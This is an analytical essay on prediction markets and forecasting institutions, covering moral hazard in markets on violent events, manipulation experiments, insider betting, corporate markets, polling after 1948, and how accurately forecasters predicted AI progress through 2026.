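In the mid-1990s an American named Jim Bell circulated an essay, "Assassination Politics", that proposed a fund to which people would anonymously send digital money, naming an official. The fund would pay whoever correctly predicted the date of the official's death. The killer would be best placed to predict that date, and Bell wanted governments to fear this.

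An ordinary market can create the same reward by accident. Suppose a contract on whether an official will be killed this month trades at 5 cents, and his enemies stake $100,000 on his survival. At 95 cents each, they get about 105,300 "No" contracts. Somebody must hold the matching "Yes" contracts, which cost about $5,300 and pay about $105,300 if he is killed. A killer who holds them makes $100,000, the amount the enemies staked. If the official is not killed, the enemies get their money back with a small profit. People who bet on his survival in good faith also add to the reward.

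The danger depends on how the reward compares with the cost and risk of causing the event. The Policy Analysis Market planned to limit bets to a few tens of dollars. Someone who staked $30 at 5 cents would hold 600 contracts and make $570 if the event happened. In practice she would have made much less, because her own purchase would have raised the price. Under the automated dealer's payment rule, with b set at $50 as in the earlier example, a $30 purchase would raise the price from 5 to 48 cents and make a profit of about $113. On Polymarket, by contrast, the soldier on trial over the Maduro raid allegedly won more than $400,000.

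In *Terrorism*, a newspaper article, Stiglitz (2003) compared betting on public events to insuring a house for 110% of its value, which gives the owner an incentive to burn it down. Bettors have acted on such incentives in sport. Gamblers paid members of the Chicago White Sox to lose the 1919 World Series, because a few players could decide the result. One person can also carry out an assassination or decide which words to use in a speech. But hardly anyone could start a war to win a bet, and the few who could have far more at stake than the winnings.

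Hanson, quoted in the Brown Political Review, responds to the fear about terrorists by arguing that attackers who traded would be "giving up information to gain money". Their purchases would raise the price and warn the authorities, much as a paid informant does. This works only if the trade is large enough to move the price visibly. In the Pentagon's small market, a $30 bet would have moved the price by 43 points and earned little. In a deep market, the same bet would earn the full $570 without visibly moving the price. A killer could also buy minutes before acting, too late for any warning to help.

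Hanson later defended markets in attacks themselves in *Designing Real Terrorism Futures*. According to *terrorism futures*, a review on an investor's blog, he argued that there is useful information about which targets and methods terrorists will choose, and that prices might only need to separate one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks. If an attack on a port would cost $1 billion, the first risk is an expected loss of $1 million and the second $1,000, so a $100,000 guard post makes sense only in the first case.

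Such low prices make the incentive worse, however. At a tenth of a cent each, $30 buys 30,000 contracts, worth $30,000 if the attack happens. For unlikely events, the exchange would therefore need to cap winnings, not just stakes.

Hanson also proposed reducing traders' anonymity. The blogger, who was sympathetic to the project, thought this was about as much anonymity as the US government would allow anyway, and asked whether anyone had tested whether anonymity improves prices. He also doubted that officials would act sensibly on the results, since they already spend much of the counter-terrorism money on political favours.

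The objection is sound for cash contracts on events that one person can cause. Capped winnings and verified identities greatly reduce the danger, but a large anonymous exchange has neither.

### What life insurance shows

Life insurance raises both of these objections, yet it became respectable. In eighteenth-century London, people could buy policies on strangers' lives, and some did so to gamble on the deaths of public figures. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 called the practice "a mischievous kind of gaming". It banned policies in which the buyer had no interest in the life insured and limited the payout to the value of that interest. A creditor could insure his debtor's life, but only for the sum he would lose.

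The rule removes the temptation in Stiglitz's example, because a buyer who can recover only what she has lost gains nothing by causing the loss. But Roth, drawing on the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, says that people still found life insurance repugnant in the early 1800s. Even now, policies on small children make people wonder about the buyer's motives.

American law later relaxed the principle. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled that a man who needed money for an operation could sell his existing life insurance policy to a doctor who had no interest in his survival. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes nevertheless wrote that a policy held without such an interest creates "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". Investors now buy policies from elderly and terminally ill people, who get the money while they are alive. The insurance industry has lobbied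 against these trades.

An equivalent rule for event contracts would let a hotel owner in Beirut insure against a war up to the amount she would lose. That would meet most of the moral hazard objection, and probably most of the disgust. It would also make the market useless for forecasting. The hotel owner would buy protection whether or not she thought war was likely, while an analyst who knows Lebanon well but owns nothing there could not trade. Insurers do forecast when they set premiums, but they rely on professionals paid to be right rather than on a crowd. The 1774 Act is a good model for hedging contracts, but it offers little to anyone who wants the price for its information.

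### Can someone rig the price?

Manipulation does harm only if someone wants a false price, can move the price, and can keep it there long enough to mislead people who rely on it. The evidence on the last two conditions is more mixed than either side usually admits.

Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. One of them made 11 rounds of trades worth $3,116, about 2% of everything traded. He used a digit from the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades carried no information. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the false prices a better chance of lasting. The contracts he pushed up returned an average of 4% within half an hour. Half of that effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve, although the effects of trades in the second half of the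 experiment took about a day to wear off.

They found the same pattern in real attacks. On 15 October 2004 one trader on TradeSports drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. The effect was statistically undetectable five minutes after the attack began, and the trader lost more than a tenth of his money. But if he wanted publicity, the attack was cheap, because it cost about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, whereas a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000.

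A study of the old Wall Street betting market found 46 newspaper charges of manipulation, fake bets or bluffing. After charges of outright manipulation in presidential races, the odds returned to their earlier range within days. In a sample that also included state and city races, prices that Democrats had allegedly pushed up were still high five days later. These are accusations rather than proven cases, but they suggest that smaller contests are easier to distort.

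In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders extra for a higher median price. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In a follow-up, Oprea and colleagues added observers who used the market to guess an outcome, and manipulators did not make the observers' guesses worse.

In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe both earlier experiments, whose manipulators they thought were too weak. They gave one manipulator four times as much cash as each of the eight ordinary traders, a third of all the money in the market. He knew the true outcome and could ignore his trading losses, because his pay depended only on how badly the observers invested. His position resembled that of a wealthy terrorist who wants to hide his target. Without a manipulator,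 the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the traders' information was 0.69 in one market and 0.59 in another. In the market with a manipulator, it was 0.02.

This result shows that a determined and well-funded manipulator can ruin a small market, but not how often that would happen, since the researchers deliberately favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of each kind. Even in the session that produced this result, the unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative.

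In theory, however, a manipulator can make the average price more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a trader who wants a particular price for its own sake. He loses money to better-informed traders, which gives more people a reason to become informed. This works only if informed people can gather more information and have enough cash to trade on it. Traders in the laboratory each had one fixed clue and far less money than the manipulator.

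In the largest field test of price manipulation, Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 Manifold markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they raised the price by 5 points in some, lowered it by 5 points in others, and left the rest alone, so the two manipulated groups started 10 points apart.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
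| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half the distortion remained after two months. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, lost 47% of the distortion in the first week, compared with 23% for the others, though this difference is only weakly significant. Busier markets also recovered faster. A follow-up on contracts in a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results, so play money was probably not the main reason the distortion lasted.

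The Iowa and Manifold results probably differ because traders in a presidential market can use polls and news to recognize a wrong price. In the Manifold markets, which averaged 27 traders, the price itself may be the best evidence available, so people learn from a false one. A 44-point fall also looks implausible, unlike a 5-point change. Sustaining a false price on a heavily watched question is expensive. The Intrade customer who may have been trying to help Mitt Romney in 2012 lost nearly $4 million.

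Manipulation matters for policy because governments mostly want forecasts on obscure questions, where prices are easiest to distort. Stiglitz added that an anonymous market invites manipulation, but people who know about terrorism won't trade under their own names. An exchange can partly solve this problem by verifying traders' identities without publishing them, though anyone with something to hide from the police would still stay away.

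### Insiders and secrets

People object to insider betting as unfair, because an insider takes money from people who could not have known what he knows, and as a betrayal, because he uses information he promised to protect. The charge of betrayal also covers leaking that information, since other people can infer it from the price.

Defenders of insider trading answer that a forecasting market exists to reveal what people know. If an engineer bets that her company's new aircraft will be late, customers learn about a delay the company was hiding. Excluding her makes the price less accurate, and honest outsiders may be unable to work out what she knows, however hard they try.

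An insider's profit comes from other traders, though. Suppose a dealer sells 100 contracts, each on a different secret operation. Ordinary customers buy 95, of which 5% pay $1. Insiders buy the other five, which all pay $1. The dealer expects to pay out $9.75, so to break even she must charge nearly 10 cents for contracts that are worth 5 cents to an ordinary customer. If enough customers notice, they leave, and the remaining traders have fewer people to trade with. Outsiders also have less reason to do research if they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer. Insiders therefore make prices more accurate when they trade but can weaken the market over time.

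How wrong it is for insiders to betray a secret by betting on it depends on whom the secrecy protects. A government planning a military raid has a much stronger claim to its employees' silence than a company hiding a faulty product. Stiglitz asked why people with information about terrorist activity should receive a reward when the authorities ought to be investigating them.

Hanson suggested temporarily hiding some prices from the public. The blogger who reviewed his paper pointed out that an exchange would also have to hide how each trade changed the trader's own balance, since the balance would reveal the price, and that people who can't see how much credit they have left may stop trading. A closed market on a classified network, like the one the intelligence agencies ran, is a simpler way to keep prices from outsiders.

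The objection to insider betting is sound for any public market on military secrets, because insiders' bets make the odds more accurate and so help reveal those secrets. It is much weaker where early disclosure hurts only the people hiding the facts.

### Corrupting the election or the decision

A published forecast can change the event it describes. In 1916 Democrats alleged that opponents were sending money to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson. One Democrat said farmers in upstate New York were "struggling between their conscience and fear" that Charles Evans Hughes would win and people would find out they had voted for Wilson. In 1926 Ogden Mills, the Republican candidate for governor, accused his opponent's backers of using bets as "indirect propaganda".

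The evidence that odds changed votes is thin. Hughes was the betting favourite in 1916 and lost the presidential election. Rhode and Strumpf found that candidates who were narrowly ahead in the odds tended to lose, perhaps because parties spent money to make a trailing candidate look like the leader, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Polls and statistical models could sway voters in the same way, and critics made that complaint about Gallup. If the possibility of swaying voters is a good reason to ban election odds, it is also a reason to ban polls. Unlike polls, betting gives people a cheap way to buy a misleading headline, as happened in the 2004 attack.

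Forecasts meant to guide a decision have a subtler problem, which Hanson calls decision selection bias. Suppose a government runs a market on the chance of a deadly attack on an embassy, with one price if it evacuates the staff and another if it doesn't. It evacuates only when it has secret warnings. With a warning, the risk of deaths is 20% if the staff stay and 10% if they leave. Without one, the risk is 1%. Traders who know how the government behaves will correctly price deaths at 10% with an evacuation and 1% without one. An official who reads those prices as the effects of the policy would conclude that evacuation raises the risk, when it halves the risk in the cases where there is a warning.

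Nobody has cheated in this example, and every price is accurate. The government could remove the bias by making a few decisions at random, but it can hardly do that when lives are at stake. The blogger thought Hanson's remedies would be politically difficult. Experts on a panel face the same problem if they don't know what officials know, although officials can at least ask them directly what an evacuation would change.

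### Harm to the people who bet

In a cash market, every dollar that one trader wins comes from another, and the exchange usually takes a fee, so customers as a group lose money. Defenders usually reply that adults may spend their money on entertainment, and that some of them are buying insurance. But Roth points out that addiction makes it doubtful whether a person is trading willingly. Gambling can also harm others, through bankruptcy and crime.

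Some bettors lose more than others. Underdogs in Wall Street's betting markets won even less often than their odds implied, so people who backed long shots overpaid. Parlays also increase the percentage a bettor loses on average. Someone who pays 52 cents for an even chance of winning a dollar loses 3.8% of her stake on average. If she combines four such bets at the same prices, the parlay costs 7.3 cents and is worth 6.25, so she loses 14.5%.

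These losses also help to pay for the forecast. The manipulator Hanson and Oprea describe makes the price more accurate by losing money to people who know more, and an unlucky gambler does the same. Without a subsidy, a cash market can reward good forecasters only if other traders lose money. A sponsor can supply that money instead, as DARPA would have done with the $50,000 set aside for the Policy Analysis Market.

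The objection is weak against Iowa's market, where nobody could invest more than $500. It is much stronger against the commercial exchanges, which have no such cap and earn most of their income from bets on sports.

### Which objections depend on cash

| Objection | Cash markets | Play-money markets and unpaid polls | Expert panels | Change of design that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from death | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Remove the payout |
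| Paying for harm | Yes | No | No | Cap winnings, verify identities, refuse events that one person can cause |
| Rigged forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attract more forecasters, show outside estimates, use a median in polls |
| Insiders' profits | Yes | No | No | Ban insiders and verify identities |
| Leaked secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep forecasts on a closed network |
| Influence on elections and decisions | Yes | If published | If published | Deliver forecasts privately, and ask directly about the effects of a policy |
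| Losses to bettors | Yes | No | No | Cap stakes and have a sponsor pay the rewards |

Removing the cash makes manipulation cheaper, because a person who enters a false forecast in an unpaid poll loses only her score. Organisers can make up for this by using the median forecast instead of the mean. If 100 people put a risk at 20% and ten impostors say 90%, the mean rises to 26% but the median stays at 20%. Impostors would need to outnumber the honest forecasters to control the median, which is easier on a question with a dozen participants than on one with a thousand.

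Delivering forecasts privately protects secrets and elections, but it also stops the public from checking or using the forecasts.

Some of the repugnance arises even without a market. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, which estimated how many tens of millions of Americans might die in different nuclear wars. Kahn had no bet on the outcome, and he wanted to reduce the number of deaths. A reviewer in *Scientific American* still called the book "a moral tract on mass murder".

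## Why does a good track record not protect a forecasting institution?

Companies have dropped most of the prediction markets they tried, including some that beat their own experts. Disgust can't be the whole reason why accurate forecasters close, because a market on next month's car sales raises almost none of the ethical objections to betting on public events. It doesn't involve anyone's death, and employees trade with points, so they can't lose their savings.

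### Prediction markets inside companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied three of the largest company markets. Google let all its employees trade, mostly on quarterly goals such as how many people would be using Gmail by a given date. The product's manager divided the possible answers into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and employees used play money to trade a contract on each range. Every quarter, their play money became tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes.

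Ford limited trading to staff with relevant expertise, who forecast weekly sales of six models and predicted which new features focus groups would like. At Firm X, an anonymous producer of basic materials, 57 hand-picked employees traded on commodity prices, economic statistics and politics. The best traders received only recognition.

Ford's prediction market for sales had a mean squared error about a quarter lower than that of the company's professional forecaster. Because the measure squares each error, the typical miss was only about 14% smaller. The comparison covers 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Google's market also cut the squared error by about a quarter, and Firm X's by 8% to 9%. But those two firms had no formal forecasts, so their markets were compared with the ranges and thresholds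 that colleagues had picked when they set up the questions, perhaps without much effort.

Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time, but this bias faded as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. Ford's market in car features was the least accurate of all. Features that employees supported only mildly rarely passed with the focus groups, although their prices implied that many would. Ford nevertheless announced in 2011 that it had rejected a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of the trading. Because prices tended to be too high, a low price was still a fair reason to drop a feature.

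Google also acted on its market at least once. The company had failed to hire an executive for an important project six quarters in a row, and traders kept betting heavily that it would fail again. A senior manager joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing", changed the plans for the job, and filled it that quarter.

A good track record did not keep these corporate prediction markets open. Google's first market ran from 2005 to 2007, and *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that it ended after its main advocates left the company. A market at Hewlett-Packard that had forecast printer sales better than the firm's own methods seems to have stopped when the firm's collaboration with Caltech academics ended. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) publicised the findings from three firms. According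 to Information Transfer Economics' *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015), Hanson replied that this depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued their markets.

At four other companies, Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned, senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, though they could not name it. They suggest three possible motives:

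- Managers who expect bad results may prefer that nobody measures their performance precisely.
- They may already know about the problem and not want to discourage the staff.
- A forecast of failure may count as inside information, so the company would have to restrict employees' share trading or tell its shareholders.

The last motive is legitimate. Google ran no markets on the goals that most affected its share price, such as advertising revenue.

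These four cases are anecdotes about unnamed firms, and Cowgill was hardly neutral, since he had helped to create Google's market. The paper also lists more than 30 other organisations that had run such markets. Unless many more cases like these four went unreported, angry managers caused only a minority of the closures.

Yagudin and his co-authors, who wrote their report for a lending company, were much more confident that firms fail to adopt these markets than about why. One possible reason they give is that a method may improve decisions enough to be worth having, but too little for managers to notice, so they drop it when the trial ends. This fits Ford's results well, since a manager would struggle to notice that the typical sales forecast had become 14% closer to actual sales. The cost is easier to see, and Yagudin's team roughly guessed that the staff time spent on Google's market cost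 $1.5 million, within a range from $50,000 to $15 million. They recommended against internal markets, but they also run a forecasting consultancy, which their report lists among the alternatives.

A group of Google employees started a second prediction market in 2020, during the pandemic. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. The first market's promising results did not keep it from closing in 2007, but they may have helped someone propose the second.

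### Polling survived a famous failure

In 1948 all three leading pollsters, Crossley, Gallup and Roper, predicted that Harry Truman would lose the presidential election. The press criticized them harshly, and a former editor of the *Literary Digest*, whose own poll had failed in 1936, was delighted.

In a later article on the affair, Lusinchi describes how the Social Science Research Council stepped in. Within days the pollsters agreed to release their data. Newspapers reported the Council's inquiry on 10 November, eight days after the vote, and its findings on 27 December. Gallup, whose judgement the Council's committee had criticised, publicly called the study impartial.

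The inquiry was quick and came from outside the polling firms, but the Council had a stake in the outcome. Congress was drafting the law that would create the National Science Foundation, and social scientists were losing their fight to be included. Many of them regarded the sample survey as their best tool, so they also stood to lose if polling was discredited.

Statisticians were also attacking the pollsters' method, quota sampling. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* explains that each interviewer had to find set numbers of people of each sex, age, race and so on, but could choose the individuals, which biased the sample. Critics wanted probability sampling, in which chance decides who gets an interview. The committee kept this dispute from becoming the centre of attention.

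The outcry in 1948 had little to do with the size of the error. Gallup had missed by seven points in 1936, more than in 1948, but people admired his accuracy then because he picked the right winner. The *Digest*, which missed by nearly 20 points in 1936, never ran another poll.

The *Digest* made a much worse error than the pollsters of 1948, but the pollsters also had advantages that the magazine had lacked. Academics, government departments and market researchers now depended on surveys and had reason to defend them. Newspapers also had no alternative, because the Wall Street betting market had gone by 1948, whereas in 1936 Gallup and his rivals had been ready to replace the *Digest*. Polling later survived other embarrassments, including the 2000 election, when, according to Brink News, most final polls had George W. Bush slightly ahead but Al Gore won the popular vote.

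### An office closed for alleged bias

The Strategic Futures Group, part of the US National Intelligence Council, had no track record to defend. Its main task was to write *Global Trends*, a report every four years on how the world might change over the following decades. The group described possible futures in prose rather than combining many people's probabilities, so it was not strictly a forecasting institution. But its closure shows how a charge of bias can end official work on the future.

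Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office, ODNI, on 20 August 2025. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* claims that the group was abolished because it had neglected its purpose and "deep state" officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. It also alleges that a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

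The fact sheet quotes nothing from the draft, so outsiders can't check the charge. The complaint about the president's priorities is an odd professional criticism, since an honest forecast will sometimes contradict government policy. One aim of the reorganisation was to save money, and Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that it would leave about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 that February. But the fact sheet estimates savings for each of four other bodies and not for this one. The main reason ODNI gave was clearly political.

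Scored forecasts might have helped a little. An agency could use them to check whether its errors favour one party's view of the world, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz checked whether Google's traders overrated outcomes that were good for the company. The forecasts in *Global Trends* were too long-range for anyone to run this check before the next change of government.

### The cases compared

| Case | Accuracy shown? | Cash at stake? | Sponsor | Main opponents | What ended or threatened it | What followed |
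|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street election betting, to the 1940s | Yes | Yes | Private commissioners | Exchanges, lawmakers, New York's mayor | Polls, legal race betting, police raids | Opinion polls |
| London Stock Exchange election market, 1910–31 | Poor | Yes | Exchange members | The exchange's council | A client refused to pay his losses | Bookmakers |
| *Literary Digest* poll, 1916–36 | Until 1936 | No | A magazine | Rival pollsters | One huge error | Gallup and his rivals |
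| Opinion polls in 1948 | Wrong winner | No | Polling firms and newspapers | Press, statisticians | Survived | Better polls |
| Policy Analysis Market, 2003 | Never opened | Planned | DARPA | Senators | A press conference | Classified market, 2010 |
| Google's first market, 2005–07 | Yes | Prizes only | Employees | None known | Advocates left | Second market, 2020 |
| Film futures, 2010 | Only in a play-money market | Planned | Two exchanges | Film studios | Act of Congress | None |
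| Classified intelligence market, 2010–20 | Partly | No | IARPA | None in public | No office took it over | INFER, then RAND |
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–15 | Yes | No | IARPA | None known | Research programme ended | A private company |
| Intrade, to 2013 | Mixed | Yes | Private company | CFTC | Missing money | PredictIt |
| PredictIt, from 2014 | Mixed | Yes, capped | A university | CFTC staff | Survived in court | Still trading |
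| Kalshi's election contracts, from 2023 | Untested when banned | Yes | Private company | CFTC | Survived in court | Still trading |
| RAND's forecasting platform, closed since late 2025 | Scored | No | RAND and donors | None known | No reason given | None known |
| Strategic Futures Group, to 2025 | Never scored | No | ODNI | A new director | Charge of bias | None named |

Eleven of the fourteen institutions closed or never opened. Four of the eleven had no known opponent, and moral objections were the immediate cause in only one case, the Policy Analysis Market.

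### Which explanations hold up

Repugnance can end a project that has a single public sponsor, but it accounts for few of the closures. If it were the main danger, forecasting without stakes would have flourished. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that institutions had hardly taken up sites such as Metaculus, even though these sites need no permission from a regulator and let nobody profit from a disaster. Kalshi, where people do bet, makes money on a scale that the Pentagon never considered.

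The threat to experts and managers has more support. It explains what happened at the four companies, and it probably discouraged intelligence analysts from citing the classified market. But Google's managers put up with an embarrassing forecast, and the intelligence agencies tolerated their market for ten years, so the threat may do more to stop such markets from starting than to close them. Prediction markets can also stay rare mainly because few firms use them. *Fail Faster*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that where few firms use them, a manager who proposes one for her own project implies that her staff won't tell her the truth. If most firms used them, refusing one would look suspicious.

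The explanation that fits the most cases is the lack of an owner or paying user. Google's market, Hewlett-Packard's and the classified one all ended when the people or offices behind them withdrew, while polls and Kalshi have customers. In Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson describes a subsidised market as a way to buy information. Once nobody is willing to pay for that information, its quality does little to keep the market open.

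This explanation can be circular, though, because anything that closes has by definition run out of people willing to keep it going. It is informative only if the owner withdrew first and for its own reasons, as happened with Google's first market and the classified one.

Wall Street's election betting markets and the *Literary Digest* poll ended because something more acceptable replaced them. The replacement doesn't have to forecast better, since polls were less accurate than the old betting odds until after 1948. Replacement doesn't explain the end of the Policy Analysis Market, which had no successor.

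Bad luck and ties to controversial people mostly affect when a forecasting institution is shut down, as John Poindexter's reputation did for the Policy Analysis Market. Weather services have scandals and accidents too, but one with a legal mandate and a permanent budget can recover.

### Results, participation and procedure

Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish kinds of legitimacy to explain why good results alone don't earn acceptance. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, borrows two of them from Fritz Scharpf. Output legitimacy comes from solving people's problems, and input legitimacy comes from their participation, chiefly through elections. Schmidt adds "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from competent, open and accountable procedures that give those affected a hearing. More output legitimacy can sometimes make up for less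 input legitimacy. Good procedure can't make up for bad results, but corrupt or biased procedure discredits an institution however good its results are.

A Brier score is evidence only about an institution's output, meaning the accuracy of its forecasts. If guilty, the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid made Polymarket's price more accurate by corrupting the procedure, and lawmakers reacted to the alleged corruption. The charge against the Strategic Futures Group was also about procedure. Gallup's claim to represent the whole population, which no bookmaker could match, was something like an appeal to input legitimacy. The 1948 inquiry repaired the pollsters' procedure, which gave them time to improve their results.

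The theory is about governments that make binding laws, and forecasts don't bind anyone. Few people mind having no say in a weather forecast. Participation probably matters most when the forecast is about the public's own choices, as in an election.

The historian Theodore Porter suggests that insiders resist numbers because experts, left alone, prefer flexible judgement. Porter (1995) argues in *Trust in Numbers* that professions adopt strict quantification under outside pressure, and that it matters most where elites are weak and trust is scarce. He says in Florin and Porter's *The Greatest Number* that accountants and engineers often felt they had to follow rigid rules because sceptical outsiders would not accept their discretion. Nineteenth-century British actuaries were strong enough to refuse such rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which depended on Congress for its projects, was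 an early user of cost-benefit analysis, although *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says it applied the method with congressional habits in mind.

Intelligence analysts are closer to the actuaries. Secrecy shields them from outsiders who might demand scored probabilities, so they can keep writing "likely". Porter's argument explains well why analysts resist such scoring, but it explains less well why the senators of 2003, who were outsiders, wanted to get rid of a numerical method.

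The numbers Porter describes gain trust because any two experts following the rules should get the same answer. Market prices and prediction polls may gain less trust this way, because a price depends on who happened to trade and a poll's result depends on a weighting formula that few readers understand. Probability sampling is closer to Porter's pattern because it replaced the interviewer's discretion with a rule.

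### What so few cases can show

Accurate forecasting institutions that closed make good stories. People mostly forget the inaccurate ones that closed, such as the London Stock Exchange's election market, and accurate ones that lasted rarely seem worth explaining. The US Weather Bureau's forecasters were overconfident about rain in 1950, but the service is still running and its forecasts are now far better.

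Looking only at accurate institutions that closed can hide a large effect of accuracy. Suppose 30% of 60 accurate institutions close, along with 60% of 40 inaccurate ones. Then 18 accurate and 24 inaccurate institutions close. Someone who studies only the 18 would conclude that accuracy gives no protection, even though it halved the risk of closure.

The table has the same weakness. Most of its cases are American, and most are known because somebody studied them or fought over them. Yagudin and his co-authors point out that academics who lose interest in prediction markets seldom publish their reasons. The record of failed company trials is therefore especially thin. The cases also overlap, because the Policy Analysis Market and the markets at Ford and Firm X all used Hanson's automated market maker.

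The Wall Street and Google cases each show that accuracy does not guarantee survival. Fourteen cases can't show how much accuracy helps, or rank the explanations with any confidence, because each closure usually had several causes. Ciocca and colleagues' list of eleven US government programmes comes closest to an unselected group, because they did not choose the programmes for their accuracy. At least nine have closed, but nobody has scored all eleven on the same questions, so the list can't show whether the better forecasters lasted longer.

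## How accurate are aggregated forecasts about AI, and who uses them?

Nobody knows how much accuracy protected past forecasting institutions, but researchers can check many forecasts about AI. On questions that resolved within a few years, most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity this century differ by more than a factor of 100, and nobody can score those estimates before they are needed.

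### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. They forecast dozens of short-term indicators and the chance of global disaster by 2100, then spent months trying to persuade one another.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists gave it a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%.

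The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting the other participants' forecasts. The best predictors of others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of every risk. That is only weak support for the low estimates, because someone can predict other people's forecasts well without special knowledge of AI.

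Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates of tiny probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute thought wording would affect the tournament's participants less, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

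### What AI then achieved

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with AI scores on three standard tests of language models and an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

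These four misses are closer to one, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all the scores. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts forecast $3.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters were more cautious about new technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

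The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, as in the intelligence agencies' tournaments, but it did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its regular surveys, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast matters such as AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects.

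Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a separate survey of a very different group. The 421 participants, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of those who worked in AI were early in their careers, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups, including his own. The table combines some of his comparisons with others from the two surveys. "Annualised" revenue is the latest month's revenue scaled up to a year.

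| Subject | Forecasters | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
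| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Year when AI solves a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | 2054 | 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

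Todd had a stake in the verdict because he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to revisit. But he records his own misses. In August 2025, for example, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP panellists expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would fall partway back to the old rate. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and at the same pace it will next reach 8%, 16% and 32%. A forecast that adds two points each time will be far too low within a few steps.

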